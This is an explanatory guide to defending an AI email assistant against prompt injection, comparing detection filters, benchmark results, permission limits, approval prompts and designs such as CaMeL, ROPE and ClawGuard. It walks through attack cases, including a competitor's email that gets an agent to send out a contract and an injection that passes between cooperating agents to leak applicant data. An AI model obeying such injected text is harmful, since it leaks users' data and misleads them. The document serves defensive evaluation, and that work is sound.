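On 9 October 2026 Google announced better injection detection for data from Workspace, its office software suite, which includes Gmail and Drive. The change is meant to find more attacks in emails, documents and files, and to raise fewer false alarms. Maya's assistant is most exposed to attacks in this kind of data, so this may be the most relevant upgrade for her company since the product's launch.

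The upgrade may not reach her assistant through Google's own MCP servers. It requires v3 or later and one of the service's two multi-region endpoints, in the US and the EU, but Google's documentation for the MCP integration specifies v1 and says customers can't change this. If that is still correct, the integration doesn't use the new detection on Gmail data.

This may soon change, because v1 retires in most regions on 17 December. Templates set to a retired version automatically use the stable one. The same rule may apply to the MCP integration, but Google hasn't confirmed it. Until then, a company that wants the newer filter on Maya's email would have to call Model Armor from its own harness, using a template set to v3 or v4.

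#### No published detection rates

Google claims an improvement with almost every upgrade. It said the March 2025 filter had "higher model quality scores" but didn't publish the scores. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* describes v3 as a new model with significantly fewer false positives and better detection, and v4 as a set of minor changes in response to reported false positives.

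None of these announcements includes a detection rate, a false positive rate or a description of the test data. Google presumably has these figures, since it reports that false positives fell, and its claims may well be true. But a drop from 5% to 2% and one from 0.05% to 0.02% would both be significant, and only the second would make the false positive rate low enough to screen a million tool results comfortably. Meta, by comparison, published the share of attacks that Prompt Guard 2 catches at a 1% false positive rate, though only for direct jailbreaks.

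Maya's company can measure the filter's false positive rate itself at very little cost. It could take 3,000 ordinary emails, check that they contain no injections and run them through a template in "inspect only" mode. If none triggered an alarm, and the emails were typical of its mail and varied enough to count as independent, the company could be 95% confident that the false positive rate was at most about 0.1%. At 500 tokens each, the emails would total 1.5 million tokens, which is within the monthly free allowance. Measuring how many attacks the filter catches is harder because it requires a collection of realistic attacks, which few companies have.

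## How well filters perform in tests

A company can judge a filter by how many attacks it stops, how much harmless text it flags and how many tasks its agent can still finish. Few tests measure all three. Many run the filter on a list of texts with no agent attached, so they can't measure how false alarms affect the agent's work. Tests with a working agent can, but they often don't count the false alarms.

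### General safety classifiers against injections

*INFUSE*, published in October 2026, tested two general safety classifiers as filters: Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Both are LLMs with about 8 billion parameters, made to spot unsafe content in conversations. Whenever an agent opened a file or ran a command, the harness first sent the result to the classifier and asked whether it was an attempt to override instructions. If the classifier answered yes, the agent received a short placeholder instead of the result.

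The researchers used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had done badly, because a filter's benefit can be measured only where attacks would otherwise succeed. They also tested three defences that don't use a filter.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, as a share of attacked runs |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing each result before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
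| Marking where each result begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Instructions to obey only the original task | 14.3% |

Each classifier prevented about a quarter of the successful attacks. *INFUSE* doesn't report how much harmless text the classifiers blocked or how many tasks the agents completed with them running, so it's hard to tell how good the detection was. A filter that withheld a quarter of all results at random might have prevented about as many attacks.

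The stricter instructions did much better, although four of the five models were tested with them on only seven of the ten tasks. With them, the share of tasks completed under attack rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B.

Safety classifiers probably do badly here because they learned to recognise harmful subjects, such as violence or weapons. Some injections in *INFUSE* ask the agent to change a version number in a project file or give an existing account administrator rights. These requests are attacks only because the user never asked for them. The competitor's email to Maya would be hard to spot for the same reason, since finance departments often ask for contracts.

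The setup may also have put the classifiers at a disadvantage, because the researchers asked their own yes-or-no question instead of using the categories the classifiers were trained on.

An earlier review, *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), found the same weakness. It compared filters built to stop jailbreaks and also tested the LLM-based ones on 203 prompt injections from a public dataset. The researchers called these filters' ability to catch injections "modest at best", though none of the injections made a filter abandon its job, which had been a reasonable worry because the filters are themselves LLMs. Even on jailbreaks, the results depended heavily on the type. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged practically every jailbreak in one collection and practically none in another.

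How often attacks succeed also depends on the harness. *INFUSE* used a simple one that gives the agent a single tool for running commands. Of 456 attacks that succeeded there, 102 (22%) succeeded again when replayed in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Some of the others might also have failed on a second try in the original harness. Still, a filter adds less protection in a product that already resists most attacks, and it raises no fewer false alarms.

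### Injection detectors in front of a working agent

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how filters affect an agent's work. They tested three small classifiers built to detect injections: Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a university project called PIGuard, and a detector from the security company ProtectAI.

Their benchmark has 60 tasks that involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party that the agent needs to follow, such as a shop's request to enter a code it has just emailed. The researchers combined the tasks with injections to make 560 attacked cases. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

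| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 27.2% | 60.0% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 1.7% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

With ProtectAI's detector in place, only 0.9% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, but the agent also completed no tasks in the runs without attacks. An agent that can't complete tasks is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions, so the low rate isn't evidence of good detection. Li and colleagues found that this detector and PIGuard couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

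Filters can stop even a better model from completing tasks, because they withhold text before the model can read it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a filter, 13.3% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI's detector.

Prompt Guard 2 was far less disruptive when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 36 of the 60 tasks with it and 32 without it, a difference that is probably due to chance. The lack of disruption fits Meta's decision to have the filter flag only explicit attempts to override instructions. But Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, completed only 29 tasks with the filter, compared with 43 without it.

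Prompt Guard 2 prevented about 28% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-4o, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell by almost 35 percentage points. When the filter detected an injection, the test harness discarded the entire tool result, including any information the agent needed. The filter probably also blocked many results whose injections GPT-4o would have ignored, which left the user's task unfinished without preventing a successful attack.

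A less wasteful design would remove only the injected passage. Li and colleagues describe a method that uses an LLM to do this, but it wasn't among the ten defences they tested.

The attacks in AgentDyn were weak by current standards. Most used one well-known template that newer models resist fairly well on their own. Without a filter, it succeeded in 0.9% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1, which left little for a filter to prevent. Stronger attacks still often succeed against newer models, but AgentDyn doesn't show whether these filters would catch them.

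### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Researchers call the flagging of harmless text "over-defence". It can happen when a detector learns which words are common in attacks instead of what makes a text an attack. *CAPTURE* (2025), another benchmark for injection detectors, also attributes many false alarms to reliance on keywords. For example, Harlow might write "please ignore my previous quote", which shares a few words with many injections.

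#### The NotInject test

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this problem, called NotInject, along with a detector that its creators renamed PIGuard in 2025. They built the test in three steps:

1. They compared a collection of known injections with a collection of ordinary requests, and picked out the words that were much more frequent in the injections.
2. They removed words that had nothing to do with injections, which left 113.
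3. They had LLMs write harmless prompts that contained one, two or three of these words.

Every alarm on NotInject is a false alarm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used it to test several general safety classifiers, with 113 prompts for each number of suspicious words. Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and WildGuard's from 0.9% to 2.7%. The last two increases amount to only four and two prompts, but the rate rose for all three classifiers.

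ShieldGemma and the researchers' own classifier raised no false alarms. A program that never raised an alarm would score the same, so this result is good only if a classifier also catches attacks.

PIGuard was designed to reduce over-defence, yet GPT-4o completed only 10% of its AgentDyn tasks with PIGuard in place. Three of PIGuard's four creators also worked on AgentDyn, so this wasn't a hostile test by a rival. The score is probably low because AgentDyn poses a harder problem than NotInject. NotInject contains harmless text with suspicious words, while AgentDyn contains real instructions that the agent should follow. A detector can learn that the word "ignore" is often harmless and still block a shop's request to enter a code.

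#### Security topics and unusual formats

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures on false alarms. Shire and Kim tested detectors on single English texts, without an agent. They included 1,472 difficult harmless texts on subjects such as computer security or how to write prompts. Of these, 872 came from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and the other 600 from a set written for the test.

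They also altered some of the harmless texts to test whether format matters. One change wrapped the text in JSON, the format of many tool results. Another surrounded it with other text, as in a long document. The last added an opening that resembled an operator's instructions, which a detector might have some reason to flag.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Difficult harmless texts flagged | Harmless texts in altered formats flagged |
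|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% | 100% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 33.2% |

Prompt Guard 2's result looks much worse than the 97.5% that Meta reported for direct jailbreaks, but the gap may come mostly from what each test counted as an attack. Only about 29% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's collection are explicit instructions to disregard earlier ones, the kind that Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag. Shire and Kim's broader definition is more useful for Maya's company.

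Shire and Kim chose texts that were likely to trigger false alarms, so the rates they found don't predict those in an ordinary inbox. But ProtectAI's detector and Prompt Guard 2 flagged harmless texts about twice as often after the texts were reformatted, which is worrying because agents read a lot of JSON.

#### Why a higher threshold may not help

Shire and Kim also trained their own detectors. The best one caught more than 95% of each type of attack and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts. It flagged 31% of the difficult harmless texts from public collections.

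Raising the threshold couldn't fix the false positives. In one training run, about 32% of the difficult harmless texts scored 0.9 or higher, and 63% scored 0.1 or lower. A threshold high enough to clear the high-scoring texts would also have let many attacks through. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range and found none that kept detection accurate while flagging at most 10% of the public texts.

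Further training on harmless examples that resembled the texts written for the test almost eliminated false alarms on those texts, but many remained on the public texts. A vendor whose filter raises few false alarms on a well-known over-defence test may have trained it on similar examples, so its customers could still see many false alarms on their own mail.

The injection tests described here mostly used fixed attacks, whereas adaptive attackers have defeated published filters, including Prompt Guard, as Dhouib and colleagues note.

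### Tests of commercial filters

Most public comparisons of Model Armor and similar services come from companies that sell competing filters. A leaderboard called *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* puts GuardionAI's own product first:

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% |
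| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% |

These figures are weak evidence. The leaderboard doesn't list the test date, filter version or threshold. Model Armor has had four versions of its injection filter and offers three confidence settings, so the 10.7% could come from a version that Google is about to retire, or from a setting meant to flag only the clearest attacks. GuardionAI may also have trained its product on texts similar to those in the test.

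The ranking method also favours sensitive filters. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The leaderboard's error rates imply that nearly six in ten of the test texts were attacks, so most of a filter's alarms can be real even if it flags many harmless texts. A filter that flags 16.3% of harmless texts would be close to unusable in real traffic, where attacks are rare. At the earlier example's rate of 100 attacks per million tool results, ModernGuard would catch 85 attacks and raise about 163,000 false alarms.

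The vendor Alice (2025) tested six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts and ranked its own first. It reported a 5.4% false positive rate for its product and mixed results for Amazon's and Microsoft's services.

Unit 42, whose parent company sells a competing product, compared the filters built into several AI platforms and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Sensitive filters often flagged harmless requests, especially requests to review code. This is plausible because Shire and Kim's results also suggest that detectors react to unusual formats and technical vocabulary. The finding deserves serious attention from software companies despite Unit 42's commercial interest.

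No known independent test of Model Armor, or of the Microsoft and Amazon services, gives a date, filter version and threshold. The low detection rates on GuardionAI's leaderboard may be wrong, but customers have no better public figures to compare them with.

### What to measure before blocking

Maya's company will therefore have to run its own tests of a filter. It can start safely by having the filter only log its verdicts, but some of the most important effects appear only once the filter blocks text.

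**False alarms by type of text.** The company should run the filter on several weeks of real tool results and have someone check the alarms. It should count false alarms separately for emails, contracts, code and error messages, because a low average can hide a high rate for one type. One of Shire and Kim's simpler detectors flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts and no medical ones. If Maya's filter did the same, it might work well on her inbox but block about a quarter of her harmless contracts.

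The company can test all of Model Armor's confidence thresholds with one run at the "Low and above" setting. It can record the confidence level of each match, then count how many alarms the higher thresholds would have removed.

To measure how many attacks are caught with and without the filter, the company needs to plant test injections in a separate copy of the system, because real attacks are too rare to provide a useful sample. The injected requests should be harmless, such as sending a dummy file to an address the company owns. Some should look like routine business messages, because a test with only obvious attacks would overstate how well the filter works.

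Test injections should also reach the agent the way real ones would. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide to automated testing, uses example attacks that a user types as prompts. Maya's company would need to put its test injections in emails, attachments and error messages. It should also run each test without the filter, because catching an injection that the model would have ignored doesn't improve security much.

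Test software can also miscount detections. Promptfoo warns that its software records a general error instead of a detection when Model Armor blocks a model's answer. A company that didn't know this could conclude that the filter had missed the attack.

Logging can't measure how many tasks the agent completes when the filter is blocking, because the agent still receives every flagged text. The company should run the same tasks in its test system with the filter off and with it blocking, both with and without injections. It needs more than AgentDyn's 60 tasks to detect a small loss, since each of those changes the completion rate by 1.7 percentage points.

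Suppose the assistant completes 270 of 300 ordinary tasks without the filter and 261 with it. In 300 attacked runs, 20 attacks succeed without the filter and 12 with it. The filter reduces successful attacks by 40% and completed tasks by 3.3%. The company would lose some completed tasks every day, but the filter would help only when someone attacked. It could still be worth using if a stolen contract would cost far more than the extra work, but it could be a poor choice for an assistant that can only look up opening hours.

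A company evaluating a filter should count the texts the filter skipped because they were too long, were in an unsupported format or arrived during an outage. A log with no alarms means little if the filter never examined the attachments. The company should also look at the slowest checks, not just the typical ones. On GuardionAI's leaderboard, half of Model Armor's checks took less than 0.4 seconds, but one in ten took more than 1.5 seconds. An agent that waits for 20 checks in a row would probably hit at least one of these slow checks.

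The company should save the test texts and record the filter's version and threshold with the results, so that it can repeat the test on each new version.

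## Limits on what an agent can do, and how they combine with filters

Suppose the competitor's email gets past the filter and the model follows its instructions. The model outputs a call to `send_mail` with the competitor's address and the text of the contract. If the harness accepts only addresses at Maya's company and a short list of suppliers, it rejects the call and the contract stays inside the company. The email's wording doesn't affect this check, because the harness only compares an address with a list.

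This is a deterministic control, a rule that ordinary software enforces without depending on a model's judgement. David C expects some risk of injection to remain whatever developers do, and recommends relying on such controls more than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

### Permissions, identities and destinations

**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access that its job requires. Maya's assistant needs to read her mail, read supplier contracts and send messages. It doesn't need to delete files or open personnel records, even if Maya can. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to treat the user's own rights as the agent's maximum and to reduce the agent's rights from there. Google Cloud also suggests policies that deny agents any tool that can change important data.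 Such policies help when a server adds a new tool without notice.

**A separate identity** makes those limits easier to set. The assistant currently acts as Maya, so it has all her access. If it had its own account, an administrator could give it access to only the supplier folder, and the logs would distinguish its actions from hers.

**Allowed destinations** restrict where data can go. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare agents in which the network allows connections only to listed addresses. A separate program holds the passwords, so the agent never has them. Both measures still work after the agent has obeyed an injection. Maya's company would need the network rule as well as the list of allowed email recipients, because stolen text can also be sent out in the address of a web image.

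These lists take work to maintain. When the company finds a new supplier, the assistant can't write to it until someone adds the address. Sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running an agent, have the same drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but says each new capability needs configuring.

### Human approval

The harness could require Maya's approval for any email to an unlisted address. Software can reliably hold the email until she responds, but she decides whether it is sent.

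Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think user approval suits an email assistant fairly well, because the user has just asked for the action and expects to see it. Approval is harder by voice than on a screen, and even a careful user could miss data hidden in a normal-looking message.

People also check less carefully as permission requests accumulate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of that coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test described by the blog Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

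Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests they read plans much more closely than single requests. For Maya, a plan might be "search mail for Harlow's quote, read last year's contract, write to Tom". She could approve it before the assistant opens any email, and the harness could ask her again only if the assistant tried to do anything outside the plan.

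### After the assistant has read a stranger's text

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

The competitor can send Maya an email, but he can't read the Harlow contract or write to Tom in her name. Under this rule, the assistant can't do those things either once it has opened his email. Harlow is also an outsider, so opening its real quote restricts the assistant in the same way, and the assistant can't finish the price comparison.

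The company can get around this by splitting the work. A second model, with no tools, reads the emails and returns only Harlow's price. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a number, so it can't contain an instruction. The main model never reads the emails, so it can keep its tools. The competitor might still get the second model to return the wrong number.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that separate actions from untrusted text in similar ways. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

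| Design | How it works | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, but the assistant can't read the quote either |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about that email |
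| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted values by name only, and a model without tools reads them | Falsify those values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data in the program |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Anything it could before, since this design targets injections in the prompt |

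They expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since strangers' text should rarely decide which actions it takes. That is true of the price comparison but not of the IT ticket, where Maya wants the assistant to carry out steps that neither of them has seen yet.

### CaMeL step by step

The best-known system of this type is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

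For Maya's request, CaMeL might produce a program like this:

```python
emails   = search_mail("Harlow quote")
new      = quarantined_llm("Find Harlow's new price", emails, number)
contract = search_files("Harlow contract")
old      = quarantined_llm("Find last year's price", contract, number)

send_mail(to="tom@example.com", body=f"Price difference: {new - old}")
```

1. A privileged LLM receives Maya's request and the tool definitions, and writes the program. It hasn't seen any emails or files, and it never will.
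2. A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It keeps the search results in variables that the privileged LLM can't read.
3. A quarantined LLM, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns a price. The competitor's passage may deceive it, but the program accepts only a number and has no line that sends a contract anywhere.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from an email is labelled as coming from that email.
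5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with a security policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks Maya.

The last two steps matter when the plan depends on an email. If Maya asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in Harlow's message, the quarantined LLM has to find that address, and an injection could make it return the competitor's instead. Willison's 2023 dual LLM design had no protection against this. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email, so a policy can require Maya's approval before anything goes there.

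CaMeL trusts the tool definitions because the privileged LLM needs them to write the program. A poisoned description could therefore affect the program, so a company that uses CaMeL still has to pin and review its tool definitions.

#### Results in 2025 and since

In the 2025 paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Two injections succeeded against CaMeL, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds neither very damaging to CaMeL's claims. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions for a payment, a case CaMeL's designers excluded. In the other, the benchmark counted an attack as successful because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word.

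Later teams confirmed the security, but their agents often failed many more tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *MetaPermit* (2026) suggests that tasks fail because the model struggles to write a complete program before it has seen any data. In 5,581 attacked cases, CaMeL kept the agent safe but left the task undone, and in 4,706 of these the agent stopped after at most two tool calls.

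Running CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) used a benchmark of professional tasks to test groups of agents that each ran CaMeL. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The same experiments showed that an injected instruction can take effect when one agent passes data to another. The researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a coordinating agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, and its privileged LLM added an email that sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

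On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Every remaining success used this gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed it by making agents pass untrusted text to each other separately from instructions, and no attacks then succeeded. They ran all these tests without policies on where data could go, so the results mostly show which actions an attacker can trigger and give little evidence about what data an attacker can steal through a planned action.

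Those policies can determine whether an attack succeeds. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL on the model MiMo-v2.5 when its policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

### ROPE

CaMeL fails some tasks, largely because it needs a complete plan in advance. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed *ROPE* as an alternative that lets the agent work in its normal loop and checks where important values came from.

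1. Before the system goes into use, an LLM lists every tool that can change something or send data out, along with the parameters that could cause harm. For `send_mail`, the recipient is one of them. Each parameter gets a default rule about acceptable sources, and a person reviews the list.
2. When Maya makes a request, another LLM reads only trusted information, mainly the request itself, and adjusts the rules to suit it. For the price comparison, it can fix the recipient as Tom.
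3. As the assistant works, ordinary software labels each tool result by its origin. It uses the email system's verified sender address and ignores whatever identity the text claims.
4. Before each risky call, the software checks that every protected value appears in a source that its rule accepts. No LLM takes part in this check.

The competitor's address appears only in his own email, so ROPE would block the call. If Maya had asked the assistant to handle Harlow's requests, an address in Harlow's verified email would be acceptable.

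On AgentDyn, where many tasks depend on information from third parties, ROPE cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there were no attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 46.7% to 36.7%, a drop of about a fifth. The next-best defence with comparable security completed 18.3%, and CaMeL completed none. Attacks that adapted to ROPE over six rounds did little better than fixed ones.

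All four models in these tests were from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist many of the same attacks unaided, so the security gain would probably be smaller today.

In one of the tasks lost under ROPE, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE treats the text of a downloaded document as untrusted, so it refused the payment, as it would have if a criminal had put their own account number in the bill.

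### ClawGuard

ClawGuard involves the user more. Before the agent calls any tool, its model drafts rules for the task, listing which websites, files and commands the agent may use. The user can correct these rules. The company can add rules that no task may override, such as a ban on reading stored passwords. Software then allows or blocks each call according to the rules, and asks the user about any call they don't cover.

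Zhao and colleagues found that ClawGuard raised the share of MCPTox attacks that failed from 62.1% to 89.5%, averaged over five models. It did better against injections in web pages and other content, where almost none succeeded. It increased token use by only about 5%.

With every request for approval denied, agents completed 87.4% as many ordinary tasks as they did without ClawGuard. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1%. Every request was also denied in the attack tests, so they did not measure security with approvals allowed. A company that wants more ordinary work done without losing security has to rely on its staff to refuse the right requests, and Hyrax's numbers on this are discouraging.

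Developers can also use the operating system to enforce limits on agents that run commands on a computer. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which compares an agent's actual file and network operations with the user's request. Argus stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and kept at least 96.8% of task performance. It uses automated judgement for unclear cases, so it isn't purely deterministic.

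### Harm within the rules

#### False content

An injection that makes the assistant report that Harlow's price has risen by 40% breaks no permission. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE, 23 worked this way, by getting the agent to recommend a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. ClawGuard had similar trouble with instructions that biased a review or a medical document, because these attacks needed no suspicious tool call for its rules to catch.

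#### Permitted actions

In another 21 of ROPE's failures, the agent sent harmful content to someone the user had chosen. In one, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article. The article contained an injection, and the agent sent her a phishing link along with the summary. The recipient was correct, and ROPE doesn't restrict what a message may contain.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) studies agents that serve several customers from one system. It tested them with an ordinary-looking business request for another customer's data. Some models refused. In all 26 cases where a model tried to get the data, the system returned it, because the interface let the agent choose the customer. A better rule would have set the customer before the model ran.

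Permissions on tool calls also can't stop a malicious tool like the fake Postmark package, which did its harm after a perfectly proper call.

#### Badly written policies

A deterministic control enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. If Maya's company allows mail to any supplier, a dishonest supplier can receive a rival's contract. In ROPE's tests, when a cheaper model adjusted the rules for each task, it loosened 67 of them, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.8, and attack success rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Forbidding any loosening reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

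Writing good policies is hard even for specialists. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's cloud permissions system. He doubts that ordinary users should have to think about such policies.

### One thousand attacks and three layers

Since each measure misses something, companies usually combine them. Suppose 1,000 malicious emails reach an assistant with three layers of protection:

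- A filter misses 10% of attacks.
- The model obeys 2% of attacks.
- The permissions allow 20% of the harmful actions that the model attempts.

If the layers fail independently, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.4$$

Independence is a strong assumption. An email that reads like a routine request from the finance department may be hard for both the filter and the model to recognise. Suppose the attacks that pass the filter deceive the model 20% of the time instead of 2%:

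$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.20 = 4$$

That is ten times as many. If each attack has the same chance of success, the probability of at least one theft rises from 33% to 98%.

The filter may help even less than this suggests. In the second calculation, 100 of the 1,000 attacks pass the filter and the model obeys 20 of them. If the model would have obeyed 2% of all 1,000 attacks without the filter, those are the same 20. In that case, the 900 attacks that the filter stopped would all have failed anyway, so it prevents no thefts despite its 90% detection rate.

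| Protection | Expected thefts if the filter and model fail independently | Expected thefts if every attack that deceives the model also passes the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, model and permissions | 0.4 | 4 |
| Model and permissions, no filter | 4 | 4 |
| Filter and model, no limits on actions | 2 | 20 |

Permissions cut thefts by a factor of five in both columns, because a list of allowed addresses doesn't depend on how an email is worded. Their failures can still be correlated, because an attacker who learns which actions the assistant can take will choose a goal that needs only those. The share of thefts that permissions fail to stop will then rise above 20%.

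Real filters probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Some correlation is likely because developers train filters and models on many of the same published attacks. Prompt Guard 2 also looks for explicit attempts to override instructions, which newer models often resist on their own. A second filter may not help much either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that earlier research found correlated errors between LLMs from different vendors, so an LLM judge from another company isn't an independent check.

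The model's 2% can also change. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Claude refused all 26 blatant injections and the current GPT-5.6 models refused all 30. Earlier GPT models obeyed 18 of 36, and the Gemini models obeyed 27 of 36. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore become much less safe without changing any of its own code.

Layers can also interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) traced most of the failures it examined on attack-free tasks to interactions between defences. For instance, a filter might replace an email with a short notice, and a later check might then reject Tom's message because the price in it no longer appears in any accepted source. Maya's company should test the whole combination, with and without each layer, instead of multiplying figures from separate tests.

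### The case for a filter

A filter is still useful to a company that has set good limits on its agents. It's cheap, it can log attacks that nobody would otherwise notice, and it may catch an injection that falsifies a summary, which no rule about tool calls can prevent. It will also prevent some thefts if its errors are at least partly independent of the model's.

The danger is that the company treats the filter as a replacement for limits on what the agent can do. David C warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Suppose Maya's company buys a filter, sees from the log that it catches nine attacks in ten, and lets the assistant write to any address because staff were tired of asking for exceptions. The expected number of thefts goes from four without the filter to somewhere between two and 20 with it. The log of blocked emails would look equally reassuring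 at either end of that range.
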